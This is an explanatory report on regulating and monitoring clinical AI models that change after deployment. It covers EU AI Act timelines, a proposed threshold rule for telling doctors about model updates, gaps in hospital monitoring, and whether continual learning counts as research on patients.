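Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required makers of certified electronic health record software to give users details of the predictive models they supply, such as the training data and test results. Such details could have helped hospitals see that Epic's first sepsis model used a different definition of sepsis from their own. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

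### Planned changes in European law

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's. Makers must show that a high-risk AI system meets set standards before they sell it, and many medical devices that use AI count as high-risk. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change to its purpose or an unplanned change that affects whether it still meets the standards. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the maker defined them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

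The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep records. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, take this to mean that medical AI must record the model version, inputs and outputs, and any time a user overrode the system. After an update, a hospital could use these records to find out which version produced a patient's result.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, and the law firm Cobalt gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, and the regulation does not define "substantial" for this purpose. A maker might therefore keep an older device outside the rules for years by making only modest updates.

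Medical devices must also comply with a separate European device law, which has its own test for significant changes. The law firm Bird & Bird expects the two tests may be hard to align. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the device law, and legislators were still negotiating in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues support the proposal but point out that it covers only changes a maker can foresee. It would not cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data in ways nobody has specified.

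### Which changes doctors should hear about

A change can be legal, planned and beneficial on average and still leave doctors with a wrong idea of how a model behaves. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a way to decide which permitted changes users should be told about. Doctors who are told nothing would rely on out-of-date experience, but notices about every change would overload them, and they might stop reading them.

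One example is a system for emergency stroke care that recommends treating a patient on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or waiting and reassessing. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the maker retrains the model on recent cases. The model's overall accuracy improves slightly and it still meets every legal requirement. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often.

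Ferrario and Hatherley would have the maker measure several aspects of the system, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. Broad levels, set in advance, determine whether the system remains acceptable. If an update moves it to a lower level, the maker may have to withdraw the update or seek a new assessment. For updates that stay within a level, they add a second rule:

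disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ is the set of measurements when the system entered use, mᵢ is the set after update i, and Δ is the distance between them. The threshold ε depends on how the system is used. The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute differences. These invented figures show how the rule would work with a threshold of 0.05:

| Measurement | At the start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
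|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Distance from the start | – | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The maker would have to tell doctors about the first update, because 0.13 is above the threshold. If it had measured only the AUC, the distance would have been 0.01 and doctors would have heard nothing. The rule therefore depends on someone deciding in advance to measure recommendations for older patients.

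The second update shows a weakness in the rule. It almost restores the original behaviour, so its distance from the start is only 0.01 and the maker would not have to announce it. But doctors who had adjusted to the first update would now expect too many transfers. The maker could avoid this by also comparing each update with the version that doctors last heard about, which in this example would give a distance of 0.12.

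The share recommended for transfer would also stay the same if equal numbers of older patients gained and lost a transfer recommendation, so the maker would need to measure the flip rate as well.

### What a notice can achieve

In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner in the triage software giving the date of the update and warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. One click would open a summary of which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction. The hospital's managers and auditors would get fuller records. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested this design, but it would put the most useful information where a doctor could see it during an emergency.

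She still would not know from the banner whether the additional transfers were right. A side-by-side comparison of the two versions, like the one Solomon and colleagues tested, might help, but a stroke team would have to study it before a shift.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want notices to make responsibility clearer. Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor follows the system's advice to keep an elderly patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The maker can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposal, the hospital would acknowledge the notice and tell its doctors about the change, so a later inquiry could establish who knew what.

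A record that a doctor closed a banner about a change to a model does not show that she understood it or had time to change how she worked. It is therefore too optimistic to conclude, as some have, that decisions made after such an acknowledgement rest on appropriate reliance. The record could also make it easier to blame her for a fault that the maker introduced. A fairer test would be whether doctors who had seen the notice made better decisions about the affected patients.

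### Who monitors models in hospitals

Notices work only if someone measures how a model has changed, and in many hospitals nobody clearly has that job. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 specialists, including doctors, computer scientists, lawyers and staff who manage clinical information systems. Most interviewees knew that models get worse over time and could describe failures, but people had usually discovered those failures by chance. None described a well-resourced, structured programme for maintaining models.

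The chief medical information officer of a major academic hospital said that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that it started with yearly checks. A yearly check could easily miss a decline as fast as the one Kopanitsa found within six months. Another interviewee recalled a non-AI laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. An AI model using those results would have received the same wrong data.

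Owens and colleagues attribute the gap partly to incentives. Hospitals fear being left behind, so they put more effort into adopting models than into maintaining them. They may also have a legal reason not to look for problems, since they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. The interviewees all did some academic work, and the researchers found many of them through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. But if large academic hospitals struggle with monitoring, smaller ones with fewer specialists probably do too.

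*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey from 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them locally for bias. These figures could include hospitals that tested a model only once, before adopting it, so they do not show how many would notice if a model's performance later declined.

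National oversight does not fill the gap. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. In September 2025 the agency asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, and Congress has since told it to report whether it needs new powers to monitor them. In 2019, Babic and colleagues recommended that regulators concentrate on monitoring and put less effort into planning future changes. Planning has so far advanced further than monitoring, but a plan is of limited use if nobody can tell when the model needs changing.

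### Whether continual learning is research

If a model learns from the patients it helps treat, those patients may also need to be told. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such learning is medical research and that the patients are its subjects. They rely on the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1978. It defines clinical practice as care designed solely to benefit an individual patient, and research as activity designed to produce general knowledge.

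Sparrow and colleagues argue that developers do research when they first train a model on patients' records, so training it further after release should also count as research. The patient usually gains nothing from this further training, because a locked copy of the model would have given her the same advice, but her data help later patients. The maker also benefits from every additional patient, so it might encourage doctors to use the model when it isn't needed, especially for people with rare diseases, whose data are particularly valuable. Some patients might undergo extra tests just to supply training data.

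They make an exception for a device that learns only to help its own user, such as an implant that adapts to one person's epileptic seizures. The exception ends if the maker uses what the device has learned to improve other people's devices.

If a model's learning were treated as research, it would normally need ethics committee approval and patients' consent, though a committee could waive or simplify consent. Shared learning would also be harder to justify, because an update that improves a model for most people can make it worse for a minority. Researchers would then be asking some patients to contribute to a change that harms people like them.

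Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients should be protected as research subjects even when the model changes only in ways the FDA has authorised. They say regulators require plans for such changes because the changes are risky. Even a real improvement can lead to mistakes if doctors misjudge how much the model has changed. They add that oversight is also needed because a researcher's aims differ from those of a doctor, who should put her patient first.

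Another objection is that hospitals constantly learn from their patients without calling it research. A ward that tracks its infections and changes how staff clean equipment is doing quality improvement, which often needs no ethics approval. Sparrow and colleagues reply that quality improvement aims at better care in one place, while a model's learning can affect patients anywhere. This reply works well for a model that its maker shares among many hospitals, but less well for a copy that learns at one hospital solely to improve care there. They accept that the comparison with quality improvement is more plausible in that case, but still think the risks call for caution.

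The argument also combines two groups of patients who face different risks. Suppose a model learns from May's patients and changes in June. May's patients face risks to their privacy and perhaps some extra tests, but a dangerous new error would harm June's patients. Consent from May's patients doesn't protect June's patients, who need someone to test the new version before doctors use it.

One compromise that Sparrow and colleagues consider could protect both groups. Makers would let a limited number of devices learn continuously, with ethical oversight, and later release the results to other hospitals. If the makers tested each release first, most doctors would receive occasional updates that could be announced and explained, and only those taking part in the research would work with a constantly changing model.
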